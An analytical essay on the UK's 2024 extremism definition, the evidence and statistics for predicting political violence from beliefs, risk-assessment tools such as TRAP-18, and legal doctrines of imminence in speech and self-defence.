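The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* describes extremism as promoting or advancing "an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with one of three aims. The first is to destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms. The second is to undermine, overturn or replace the country's system of liberal parliamentary democracy. The third is to intentionally "create a permissive environment" in which others can do either.

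A person can meet this definition without committing or planning violence, for example by infiltrating public institutions to further a hateful ideology or by giving extremists an uncritical platform. The government acknowledged that most extremist activity is legal.

It also specified that merely holding a belief is not extremism, and neither is lawful protest or campaigning to change the law. "Intolerance" means an actively repressive approach, not just strong dislike. Officials should look first for intention and, if that is unclear, for a pattern, which usually means at least three instances in six months.

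The 17-year-old has probably posted more than three times in six months, so whether he meets the definition would depend on his aim. Praising violence against a group is one of the government's examples, but only if the purpose is to deter members of that group from using their rights. If he praises the attackers only because he thinks they were brave, he does not meet the definition. An official who has only the posts may find it hard to tell what his aim is.

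The government wrote the definition to help its departments decide which organizations to fund and meet. The definition created no new offence, and a Home Office minister confirmed in February 2026 that it still stood and was not statutory (Parallel Parliament, *Counter-Extremism Strategy Debate*, 2026). In March, ministers promised in the UK government's *Protecting What Matters* to embed it across government, working with frontline partners such as the police. Officials who deal with individuals may therefore come to rely on a definition designed mainly for choosing organizations to work with.

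### Whether a permissive climate is a harm

Six days after the definition appeared, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence for and against it, recorded in *Government proposals on extremism* (2024). Sara Khan, a former Commissioner for Countering Extremism, argued that extremists create "a climate of incitement" while taking care to stay within the law. She pointed out that anyone may praise the man who murdered the MP Jo Cox, even to children, as long as they do not encourage another attack. The 17-year-old's posts fall into this gap in the law.

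Khan also argued that extremists already restrict the freedom of others, including women, gay people, Jews and Muslims. This is the stronger part of her case, because people who are afraid to speak or worship are harmed even if no attack follows. The claim that a permissive climate leads to violence needs more evidence. In *Protecting What Matters*, ministers cite the riots of summer 2024 as proof of how quickly online radicalisation can turn into violence, but one episode cannot show how much violence a permissive climate adds.

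Ruth Ehrlich of the civil liberties group Liberty told the committee that researchers and others had widely discredited the "conveyor belt" theory, which holds that people move from extreme ideas to terrorism. That counts against predicting that the 17-year-old will become violent because of his opinions. Khan could still be right, because a hostile climate could encourage a few violent people even if most of those who create it never hurt anyone. But that harm accumulates from many people's contributions, so it gives little reason to intervene on any one of them.

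Ehrlich's main objection was that vague wording could catch people who merely criticize the government, which Mythen and Baillergeau had also said of Britain's earlier definition. She singled out the word "undermine" and said she did not know what a permissive environment was. A future government could use such words against movements it disliked. Humanists UK, in *Extremists ‘negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others’* (2024), accepted that the country needed a definition but reported concerns that parts of this one were "broad, vague, and potentially arbitrary".

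The text does not support the broader fear of some critics that almost any radical politics could qualify. The government's notes describe parliamentary democracy as including a monarch as head of state, so a republican wants to replace part of the system. But he is exempt if he campaigns democratically, and his ideology would also have to be based on violence, hatred or intolerance. Officials must still judge what an ideology is based on and what its supporters intend, which can be difficult. Baroness Kennedy, a member of the committee, mentioned Irish republicans who think the violence of the Troubles was worthwhile because of the settlement that followed. An official could see that view as either a historical judgement or an excuse for terrorism.

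In November 2026, Christian Today reported in *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* that a leaked Home Office paper associated Christian extremism with a belief that immigration and multiculturalism threaten traditional values. The paper rated the threat of violence as low and identified no British attack motivated mainly by the ideology. It also said that Christian nationalism is not extremist in itself, so it did not simply treat conservative Christians as extremists. A critic asked why the Home Office had written the paper if the threat was so low. The answer is that the 2024 definition is wide enough to cover an ideology even when the risk of violence is low.

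An internal Home Office review recommended focusing on behaviour instead of ideology, but ministers rejected it, as Middle East Eye reported in *Home Office ministers reject their own department's review of counter-extremism policy*. A focus on behaviour would fit harassment better and also cover young people who are fixated on violence but have no ideology.

The choice of harm also determines how much anyone has to predict. The 17-year-old may already be contributing to a permissive climate with every post, so an official who counts that climate as the harm could call him harmful without asking what he will do next. An attack is a far graver harm, but he has not begun one and probably never will, so anyone who wants to intervene to prevent it must first estimate how likely it is.

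## Estimating how likely a believer is to do harm

Suppose the teacher fears that the 17-year-old will copy one of the attacks he admires. She mostly knows about his opinions. To estimate the danger, she would need to know how many people with similar opinions ever attack anyone, and whether anything else about him makes an attack more or less likely.

### Radical opinion and radical action

After the attacks of September 2001, several researchers described radicalisation as a series of steps. In Fathali Moghaddam's staircase model of 2005, a person starts with a sense of injustice, comes to think that terrorism is justified, joins a terrorist group and finally learns to see civilians as legitimate targets. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) object in *Understanding Political Radicalization* that this makes moving from radical opinion to radical action just one more step. They replace the staircase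 with two pyramids, one for opinion and one for action.

The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at its base, then sympathisers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it, then people who justify violence, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to use it. The action pyramid has people who do nothing for the cause at its base, then legal activists, then people who break the law for it, and at the top terrorists, who break the law by targeting civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone can be high in one and low in the other. The 17-year-old may be a sympathiser or may justify violence, depending on what he means by praising the attackers' bravery. He is at most an activist in the action pyramid.

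Opinion polls give a rough idea of how many people with radical opinions act on them. McCauley and Moskalenko report that at least five per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, while perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist action. They conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Suicidal thoughts show a similar pattern. About 45 per cent of American college students report having had them, and five per cent ever attempt suicide.

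The 99 per cent figure is not a base rate, because it has no time period and no threshold for how serious the action must be. If one in a hundred people with radical opinions acted over ten years, about one in a thousand would act each year, and even fewer would kill.

The model also implies that a search for radical opinions will miss some dangerous people. Some join violent groups out of love for a friend, for status or revenge, or to escape their problems, and adopt the ideas later or not at all.

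Lone attackers are the hardest case for the model, since no group draws them into violence and their opinions may seem to lead straight to it. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that many resemble school attackers, with a grievance, few friends, depression and some experience of weapons. They admit that others fit this profile less well. Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. But even a fervent believer may do nothing for a long time. Humam al-Balawi wrote violent jihadist posts for months. He attacked a CIA base in Afghanistan as a suicide bomber only after Jordanian intelligence had sent him to Pakistan. Means and opportunity may therefore explain more than motive. The teacher might learn more by finding out whether the boy can get a weapon than by asking him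 more about his opinions.

In their later *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more attention to what people think the public believes, since this can encourage or discourage violence. A boy whose whole forum seems to approve of attacks may greatly overestimate how many people would admire him for one.

### How much a belief adds to the estimate

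Opinions are useful evidence because a belief can greatly raise a person's chance of doing harm, even if that chance remains small. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 5,000 think political violence is justified. Over ten years, 50 of those 5,000 commit an attack, and so do ten of the other 95,000. People who justify violence are then 95 times as likely to attack as everyone else, but 99 per cent of them do not attack in that time.

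The fullest evidence about real people comes from a meta-analysis by Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021). *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* pooled the results of 127 studies from 20 mostly wealthy democracies. It separated radical attitudes (support for political violence), radical intentions (willingness to take part in it) and radical behaviour (taking part, including in violence too minor to count as terrorism). It reported how strongly each factor correlated with these outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the factor and the outcome rise together perfectly.

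| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Religious conversion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01* |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Deviant friends | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Online contact with extremists | – | – | 0.31 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Previous imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |

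A dash means there was no pooled estimate, and an asterisk marks a correlation that could easily be zero. Radical attitudes have a moderate correlation with behaviour, about the same as having deviant friends and weaker than having a criminal record. Previous imprisonment has the strongest correlation, but that figure comes from only two results. Converts are somewhat more likely than others to hold radical attitudes but apparently no more likely to act on them, so an official who treats conversion as a sign of violence may be using evidence about opinions to predict behaviour.

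These correlations do not establish how likely the 17-year-old is to do harm. Some studies of behaviour compared known terrorists with other people, and the size of the correlation in such studies depends partly on how many terrorists the researchers included. Results also varied widely between studies. Most studies measured everything at one time, so they cannot show that a factor came before the violence, let alone caused it. Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that most attitudes and experiences are too weakly related to radicalisation for programmes that target them to reduce the risk much. This is discouraging for preemptive influence, though persuading one person could still prevent an attack.

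The boy is young and male, and he may be in contact with extremists online. He has no criminal record, has never been in prison, and still goes to school. Even if his risk factors together made an attack five times as likely, they would raise a chance of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 20,000.

### How the assessment tools work

Professionals who assess the risk a particular person poses often use a structured tool. An actuarial tool adds up fixed items and converts the total into a level of risk. Most tools for violent extremism instead use structured professional judgement, in which the assessor considers every factor on a list but decides how much each one matters and reaches an overall view. *Risk and Threat Assessment Instruments for Violent Extremism* (Clesle, Knäble and Rettenberger, 2024) describes nine tools, three of which come up often in this field.

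The prison and probation service in England and Wales uses the Extremism Risk Guidance, or ERG22+, mainly for people convicted of terrorist offences. A trained forensic psychologist or an experienced probation officer considers 22 factors, usually within a year of the conviction and with the help of interviews. Thirteen factors concern engagement, or what drew the person to a group or cause. Six concern the intent to offend, and three concern the capability to offend. The method produces no score, although users often add the factors up. An assessment form used in Prevent is based on it.

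The Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, or VERA-2R, comes from Canada. Trained psychologists, police officers and intelligence staff use it in several parts of the world, for suspects as well as convicted offenders. They rate 34 factors as low, medium or high, covering beliefs, social context, intention, history, capacity, motivation, and things that reduce the risk. They then give an overall rating on the same scale, without a numerical probability.

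The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is used to assess people who already worry the police or a clinician. The assessor records whether each of 18 items is present, absent or unknown. Eight are warning behaviours that tend to appear shortly before an attack, and ten are longer-standing characteristics, such as a history of criminal violence. The assessor then decides which cases need attention first and how to monitor them.

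If the teacher called the police, TRAP-18 would probably suit the 17-year-old best, since the other two are mostly for prisons, courts and security agencies. *Dealing With Radicalised Youth Offenders* describes a youth justice unit in New South Wales that uses TRAP-18 to help assess young people in the community who seem to be moving towards a lone attack. The unit has found it less useful for managing those in custody. Little research covers people his age. The plan for a systematic review, *Prevalence and Risk and Protective Factors for Radicalization Among School‐Aged Youth*, calls the field "nascent", and its first question is how common radicalisation is among school pupils.

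### Whether the tools predict violence

A tool is reliable if different assessors reach the same answer about the same person. Researchers measure this with statistics such as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* reports a kappa of 0.93 when two experienced researchers applied ERG22+ to 50 cases. When 33 trained practitioners applied it to two cases, the figures were 0.47 and 0.59. Two officials could therefore read the same file on the 17-year-old and disagree about several factors.

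Assessors who agree with each other can still be wrong. To test a tool's predictive validity, or how well it forecasts what people later do, researchers must assess people first and then wait. The same review found no such study published by the end of 2021 for any of the six tools it covered. In the existing studies, researchers already knew whether the people they scored had gone on to commit violence.

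TRAP-18 did well in those backward-looking tests. Across four studies with 238 people in total, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with violence, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for established tools that predict ordinary crime or violence. The review questions this unusually high figure. An assessor who knows that a man became a bomber may see warning signs in details that would otherwise have seemed trivial. The study with the highest result included only two violent people among its 44 subjects. The tool's lead developer, who may earn royalties from it, also took part in most of the research on it.

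Later studies give little reason for more confidence. In *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (2024), two trained assessors applied VERA-2R to 50 extremist offenders in Australia. Their ratings agreed well, and the violent offenders had different risk profiles from the others, but the tool's predictive validity was low. *Assessing the risk of violent extremism in prisons* (Lobato, Chiclana and colleagues, 2026) compared VERA-2R with another tool, DRAVY-3. Research on prisoners can help a parole board, but a teenager who has committed no offence differs from prisoners in the respects that seem to matter most, such as criminal record.

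### Judging people by what they write

Most of the evidence about the 17-year-old is text, and a computer can read far more of it than any psychologist can. A text classifier is a program that learns from posts that people have labelled, perhaps as extremist or harmless, and then labels new ones. An accurate classifier labels posts much as those people would have. But their labels describe the posts, not what the writers did afterwards, so the classifier may place the boy accurately in the opinion pyramid and still reveal little about his place in the action pyramid.

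To train a program to recognize future attackers, developers would need writing by many people who later attacked and by many similar people who did not. Attackers are too rare to supply much of the first kind. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* describes a study in which researchers found evidence bearing on 17 of the 18 TRAP-18 items in the manifestos of lone actors. But all the writers had planned or committed attacks, so the study could not show how often harmless people write the same things.

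Some programs also look at behaviour over time. Clesle and colleagues include INSiGHT (Investigative Search for Graph-Trajectories), an American tool focused on Islamist extremism. A sequence of actions should reveal more than a single post, but false positives are a problem for any program that searches a large population.

### The arithmetic of rare violence

If 1 in 100,000 people will commit serious violence in the coming year, a population of 10 million contains 100 dangerous people and 9,999,900 harmless ones. A test that flags 90 per cent of the dangerous people, a share known as its sensitivity, would find 90 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless people, it would flag 99,999 of them, and only about 1 in 1,100 of all the people it flagged would be dangerous.

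The general formula for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are dangerous, is:

**PPV = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

Here *p* is the base rate, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the share of harmless people whom the test wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, the share of flagged people who are dangerous depends almost entirely on *f*. A test that found all 100 dangerous people would raise that share only slightly, to about 1 in 1,000. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, a test that found 90 of the 100 could wrongly flag only 90 harmless people, or about 9 in a million.

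Assessors usually see people whom a teacher, a relative or a police officer has already found worrying, and this group should contain a higher share of dangerous people than the whole population. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 referred people are dangerous. A test with 80 per cent sensitivity flags 80 of the 100 dangerous people and clears the other 20. If its specificity, the share of harmless people it correctly clears, is 90 per cent, it also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless people. Of the 1,070 people flagged, 80 are dangerous, which gives a predictive value of about 7.5 per cent.

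A flagged person in this group is more than seven times as likely to be dangerous as the average person referred, so the test is informative. But more than nine in ten of the flagged people are harmless. These figures assume that 1 per cent of referred people are dangerous. If the true share is 1 in 1,000, the same test flags eight dangerous people and 999 harmless ones, and its predictive value falls below 1 per cent.

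A published result can also look better than it would be in use if the base rate was higher in the study. Clesle and colleagues cite a German study of violent and non-violent Islamists, in which a cut-off score on TRAP-18 had a sensitivity of 65 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Of the people above the cut-off, 81 per cent were violent, which implies that about a quarter of the sample was violent. Among the 10,000 referred people, with 1 per cent dangerous, the same cut-off would flag 65 dangerous people and 495 harmless ones, so only about 12 per cent of those flagged would be dangerous.

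A second assessment can help. If assessors applied another test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity to the 1,070 flagged people, 64 dangerous people and 99 harmless ones would remain flagged, a predictive value of 39 per cent. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the second assessor reads the same posts and the first assessor's concerns, many of the same harmless people will be flagged again. A visit to the 17-year-old's home might add more than a second opinion on his file, because it would provide new evidence.

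### Sarma's case against scoring

In *Risk assessment and the prevention of radicalization from nonviolence into terrorism* (2017), the psychologist Kiran Sarma argued that actuarial tools cannot work for people who might be moving towards terrorism, because terrorism has a low base rate and is difficult to assess in other ways. He also objected on ethical grounds, since an assessor may label someone "at risk" of terrorism who was never heading for violence, and then impose unnecessary measures on him.

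Such a label can have serious effects even when no crime is alleged. In the opinion article *New McCarthyism or rule of the law*, Bianchi complains that European prison authorities use tools such as VERA-2R and ERG22+ to produce a risk index for prisoners, which affects where they live and how closely staff watch them. Security officials make these decisions without a judge, and a Muslim prisoner's way of praying or views on foreign policy can become part of the evidence.

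Sarma wanted professionals to keep assessing risk and thought that tools for organizing information were still valuable. *Assessing Risk for Terrorism Involvement* similarly favours a systematic and transparent process, for both fairness and security. Allely and Wicks (2022), in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, think that accurately predicting an individual's violence is probably impossible, but that professionals can prevent violence if they concentrate on observable behaviour and manage the threat it suggests.

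This is sensible advice about procedure, but a psychologist who declines to calculate a score still judges some harmless people to be dangerous, even if nobody has measured how often. No study in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* tested whether practitioners' overall judgements using these tools predict violence. A structured assessment may still be better than a hunch, because it makes the assessor look for facts that count against the suspicion and leaves a record that someone else can challenge. But a high-risk rating doesn't mean that the person will probably attack.

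### Why success is hard to recognize

If all 1,070 flagged people get mentors and none of them attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the mentors prevented 80 attacks or none. The same is true for a single boy, because if the mentoring works, the attack that would have shown it was needed never happens.

This also distorts later research on the test. If the mentors dissuade half of the 80 dangerous people, researchers will count 40 attacks among the 1,070 and estimate the predictive value at under 4 per cent, half the true figure. Police work distorts research in a similar way. One study of TRAP-18 compared people who had completed attacks with people whom the police or others had stopped. Five items differed significantly between the groups, and two were more common among those who had been stopped. A person the police arrest on the way to an attack is still dangerous, so such a comparison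 measures luck and police skill as well as the danger each person posed.

The usual way to test whether mentoring prevents violence is a randomized trial, in which some flagged people get a mentor and others do not. If 7.5 per cent would commit serious violence without a mentor and mentoring halved that share, a trial with about 600 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But about 45 of the 600 people without mentors would then commit serious violence, and few officials would agree to let that happen. If only 1 in 1,000 would do so without a mentor, the ethical problem would be smaller, but each group would need about 47,000 people. Researchers could instead compare people who get help at once with people on a waiting list, but staff would probably move the most worrying cases to the front, which would bias the comparison.

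### From a group to one person

Even a perfectly accurate figure would describe a group. If 7.5 per cent of people flagged by a test are dangerous, it is not obvious what this implies about the 17-year-old, who either will attack someone or won't. He also belongs to many groups. The share of future attackers may be lower among boys with no criminal record than among boys who praise attackers online, and different again among boys whose classmates report them. A narrower group resembles him more closely but contains fewer people, so there is less evidence about it.

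Restricting someone because of how others like him have behaved is also open to a moral objection. If an inspector knows that 95 of the 100 passengers on a train have no ticket and fines one of them without checking, the passenger probably deserves the fine. But he can fairly complain that the inspector knows nothing about him in particular, and would have had the same evidence if the passenger had paid. The 17-year-old could make a similar complaint if officials restricted him because of what other people with his profile had done. His complaint would be stronger, because he is far less likely to do harm than the passenger is to lack a ticket, and he has no way to prove that he won't.

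The standard reply is that all evidence about a person depends on generalisations about other people. Buying a knife and studying a mosque's opening hours is evidence of an intended attack only because people who do both are more likely to be planning one. A teacher who says she knows the boy and he would never hurt anyone is relying on her experience of what gentle boys usually do. If officials had to ignore every inference from other people's behaviour, they could not predict anything about the boy or use evidence like the teacher's to clear him.

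Group frequencies do tell us something about individuals, and an official who has to choose which of two boys to visit first would be foolish to ignore them. But a fact can have predictive value without being a fair reason to act against someone. In Wolfowicz and colleagues' results, being male correlates more strongly with radical behaviour than holding radical attitudes does, yet nobody thinks that a boy should lose any freedom for being male. He did not choose his sex and cannot avoid the suspicion by behaving differently. If he buys a knife and scouts a mosque, however, he could have chosen not to, and he can be asked to explain why he did.

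The objection therefore applies more strongly to restricting the 17-year-old than to talking to him. A teacher who starts a conversation because boys like him occasionally become violent imposes little on him if she is wrong, and she may learn something about him that she could not have learned from statistics.

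## How near in time the harm must be

A 1 in 1,000 chance that the 17-year-old will attack someone could cover this weekend or the next 40 years. The longer period leaves far more time for him to change his mind, or for the police to notice him preparing an attack, so the two risks call for different responses.

Imminence is the requirement that a harm be about to happen, not merely likely at some time. Lawyers have argued about it mainly in relation to punishing speech and using force in self-defence. Like preemptive influence, both involve a choice between acting on a danger now and waiting until it is closer.

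### Hand's formula

In 1919 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could punish words that created a "clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress has a right to prevent. He did not say how near a danger had to be to count as present. The question became important in *Dennis v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1951. A jury had convicted leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. They had not attempted a revolution or set a date for one, but the jury found that they intended to bring one about "as speedily as circumstances would permit".

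Learned Hand, who wrote the appeal court's opinion in the case, asked "how long a government, having discovered such a conspiracy, must wait", according to Middle Tennessee State University's account, *Dennis v. United States*. He answered that a court should take "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability", and ask whether it justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. This amounts to multiplying severity by probability and leaves out time, so a distant danger counts for less only if the distance makes it less probable.

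Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted the formula in an opinion that three other justices joined, and the Court upheld the convictions. Vinson wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He thought even a revolt certain to fail would do enough damage to justify preventing it. His evidence of danger was the party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and tense relations with communist states.

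Robert Jackson, another justice, also voted to uphold the convictions, but he didn't think a court could estimate the danger. Judges would have to predict how well communist propaganda would work, when the party would strike and how fast the government would decay. Jackson called this "a prophecy" and thought the answers would only reflect the judges' politics. He would have kept Holmes's test for hot-headed speeches on street corners and dropped it for organized conspiracies, which he thought Congress could punish without proof of a present danger. He argued that if the government had to wait for imminent action, it would move too late. He pointed to Czechoslovakia, where the Communist Party had enjoyed freedom of speech, entered the government, gained control of the police and then seized power during a crisis.

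### The Brandenburg test

Eighteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set a much stricter rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed 12 hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross. The leader said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". He also announced a march on Congress for the Fourth of July. Only the participants and the news crew were there. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

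The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is aimed at producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The Court distinguished teaching that violence is morally necessary from preparing a group to commit it. It did not overrule *Dennis*. A footnote treated that decision as consistent with the new principle, which is hard to reconcile with Vinson's remarks about waiting for the putsch. William Douglas, who had dissented in 1951, wrote separately that *Dennis* had distorted Holmes's test "beyond recognition", and that the threats in such cases had been "often loud but always puny".

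In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "imminent" literally. Police had just cleared demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly, with an obscenity, that they would take the street "later" or "again". The Court overturned his conviction because at worst he had advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time". William Rehnquist argued in dissent that Hess could also have meant that the crowd should go back more or less at once.

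### One speaker under both tests

Suppose a man tells 40 loyal followers that they must be ready to seize the state capitol by force when the country next falls into crisis. Hand's formula could allow the state to punish him even if the chance of a seizure is small, because the harm would be so great. The Brandenburg test protects his speech, even if he repeats it every week, because he hasn't urged anyone to act soon. If he instead tells an armed crowd on the capitol steps to go in, both tests allow the state to punish him.

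The Brandenburg test can also allow a restriction on speech that Hand's formula might not. If the man urges an excited crowd to pull down a garden fence, the lawless action is imminent and likely, and the wording of the Brandenburg test sets no minimum severity. A judge using Hand's formula might decide that damage to a fence is too minor to justify restricting speech.

In the United States, the Brandenburg test would protect the 17-year-old's posts, because praising the bravery of past attackers does not urge anyone to act now. Under Hand's formula, his protection would depend on a judge's guess about a very small chance of a very grave harm. British law, which applies to him, protects him less than American law would, because the offence of encouraging terrorism does not require violence to be imminent.

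### Why the later test needs fewer forecasts

When the harm is grave enough, the result of Hand's formula depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate. If a judge thinks a revolution would be a million times as bad as silencing a speaker, the formula requires him to silence anyone who raises the chance of a revolution by more than one in a million. But he has no way to tell whether a speaker raises it by one in a million or one in a hundred million.

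A court that applies the Brandenburg test must still make a forecast, because the action has to be likely. But the forecast covers only minutes or hours, and the judge can consider the mood of the crowd, what its members are carrying and how far they are from the target. It also soon becomes clear whether the forecast was right. Jackson observed in the U.S. Supreme Court that the danger from a street-corner speech "has matured by the time of trial or it was never present". He was arguing that conspiracies should be treated differently, but his point is equally a reason to distrust any punishment that depends on a danger which neither matures nor goes away.

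Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, gives two further reasons for refusing to weigh costs against benefits in each case. The government, which wants to silence the speaker, usually knows more about the supposed threat than the court does. Judges, like other people, also tend to overestimate frightening but very unlikely dangers. On his account, the Supreme Court corrects for both problems by setting a minimum probability and disregarding any threat below it. A teacher who has recently watched a film about a school massacre could overestimate a danger in the same way.

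The drawback of this test is that a court will protect some speakers whose followers commit violence months later. Police can still arrest followers who buy explosives or agree on a target, so the test delays only action against the speaker. But this safeguard would fail in a case like Jackson's example of Czechoslovakia, where a movement gains control of the police before it does anything openly violent.

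The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes a case in which a US federal appeals court suggested that a protest organizer might have to pay damages for what another protester did. A lower court later ruled in the organizer's favour, but the appeals court's suggestion still stands. Liability for negligence normally depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, so it could let courts again rely on predictions of more distant harm, which the Brandenburg test excludes.

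### The *Caroline* and preventive war

States have a similar dispute about when they may attack first. In 1837 British forces from Canada destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that a state acting in self-defence must do nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers still cite his words as the standard for striking before an attack. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the incident, explains that scholars disagree about whether the raid itself met that standard.

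The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait until the attack has happened. Others think the Charter preserved the older right to strike first when an attack is imminent. Ferzan, in *Defending Imminence* (2004), reviews how governments have reacted to first strikes. In 1967 Egypt closed a strait to Israeli shipping and massed troops on the border, and most states did not condemn Israel for attacking first. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Many governments accepted that a state may forestall an attack, but saw too little evidence that an Iraqi attack was imminent. The legal scholar George Fletcher draws the same contrast in FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense*, where he calls the reactor only a potential threat.

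The American government rejected this limit in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which argued that terrorists and hostile states could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning, so the United States had to act even without knowing when or where an attack would come. This applies Hand's reasoning to war, since the harm is so severe that a low or unknown probability seems enough to justify acting. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly on the ground of self-defence, and found no weapons of mass destruction.

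Ferzan separates two mistakes that a preventive war may involve. The evidence may be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons. But even if a hostile government does have such weapons, that does not show that it is attacking anyone. A missile in flight is about to hit something, whereas a country that owns missiles is a threat only in the much weaker sense that it could decide to fire them. When officials call this weaker kind of threat "always imminent", she argues, they no longer require imminence, though they still use the word. She also warns that if the weaker kind were enough to justify an attack, two hostile neighbours such as India and Pakistan would each have a right to attack the other.

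### Imminence as a sign of necessity

Many criminal lawyers think imminence matters only because it usually shows that force is necessary. If an attack is a month away, the victim can normally call the police or leave, and the attacker may change his mind. On this view, a person who has no such alternative may use force earlier, if that is the last effective opportunity to prevent the harm.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson supports this reading with the example of a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. The captive could kill the kidnapper and escape any morning when he brings food. It seems absurd to make the captive wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife, when he will probably lose. In *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, Allhoff (2019) argues more generally that if force is the only way to stop an attack, a rule that also requires the attack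 to be imminent forbids the victim's only defence.

Judy Norman lost her case under that rule. Her husband had beaten her, forced her into prostitution and repeatedly threatened to kill her. When she left, he found her and brought her home. One night she shot him while he slept. In 1989 the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that the jury did not have to consider self-defence, because she had not faced an imminent attack.

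### Imminence as the start of an attack

Ferzan agrees that imminence often shows necessity, but argues that it also matters in itself because self-defence is a response to aggression, and aggression requires an act. She treats imminence as the *actus reus* of aggression, using the legal term for the conduct that makes up a crime. Imminence shows that the other person has begun to act, rather than only thought about it or acquired the means.

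She tests the necessity reading with the case of a man who is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous, always carries a gun and draws quickly. The man reasonably believes that the friend will kill him on learning of the affair, and that it will then be too late to defend himself. If necessity were the whole test, the man would be allowed to kill the friend now, while the friend knows nothing and wishes him no harm.

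In Ferzan's next example, there is now a 30 per cent chance that someone will try to kill you, and you have a 70 per cent chance of stopping him if you strike first. Later the chance of an attack may rise to 70 per cent while your chance of stopping it falls to 30 per cent. If you care only about defending yourself effectively, you will strike now. But seven times in ten you will be striking a person who would never have attacked you. Ferzan objects that this trades one life against another without regard to what the other person has done.

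Ferzan also argues that the captive in the kidnapping case may use force because his captor is already wronging him by holding him, whether or not the captor intends to kill him. She thinks the same is true of a woman whose husband will not let her escape. These cases therefore do not show that force is justified before any wrong has begun.

Ferzan concedes that imminence can be too strict a requirement. In an example she takes from the legal philosopher Robert Schopp, two people are hiking across a desert, and one has already tried to kill the other. The attacker, carrying a box of rat poison, then passes his injured companion and vows to poison the next water hole, which the companion needs to reach. The death may be days away, but Ferzan would let the injured hiker act because his enemy has announced his intention, made earlier attempts and has the means to succeed. With this concession,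 her requirement becomes an act of aggression, which can begin well before the harm is near. Nearness in time is only the usual evidence of such an act.

### Beliefs and the last opportunity to persuade

Gentle influence probably works best early. The 17-year-old can drop his admiration now without losing anything. If he tells his forum that he will carry out an attack, backing down will embarrass him, and once he is on a bus with a knife, probably no one will argue with him. But the evidence improves as persuasion becomes less likely to work. At present there are only his posts, but later there might be a purchase, a chosen place or a farewell message.

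The necessity reading seems to favour early influence, since the last opportunity to persuade the boy may come years before any attack. But if persuasion fails, the state can still keep him away from weapons or arrest him for preparing an attack, whereas Robinson's captive has only one means of escape. Someone who says that influence is necessary now must show that those later measures would probably fail. That may be true of a lone attacker with a kitchen knife, who needs almost no preparation, but it is less plausible for a group that has to obtain explosives.

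The captive also knows the date of his death, whereas nobody knows when, or whether, the boy's opinions will harden. Any day could be the last effective opportunity, so the rule would allow officials to act whenever they liked, even before the opinions existed. A lonely 11-year-old who has never heard of the attackers may be easier to influence than he will be at 17, just as the jealous friend is easiest to kill before he learns of the affair.

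On Ferzan's reading, neither the boy's admiration nor posts that urge nobody to act count as aggression, so his thoughts alone would not justify defensive force against him. If he named a mosque, tried once to get inside with a knife and promised to return, he would have begun an attack even if he planned to wait a month.

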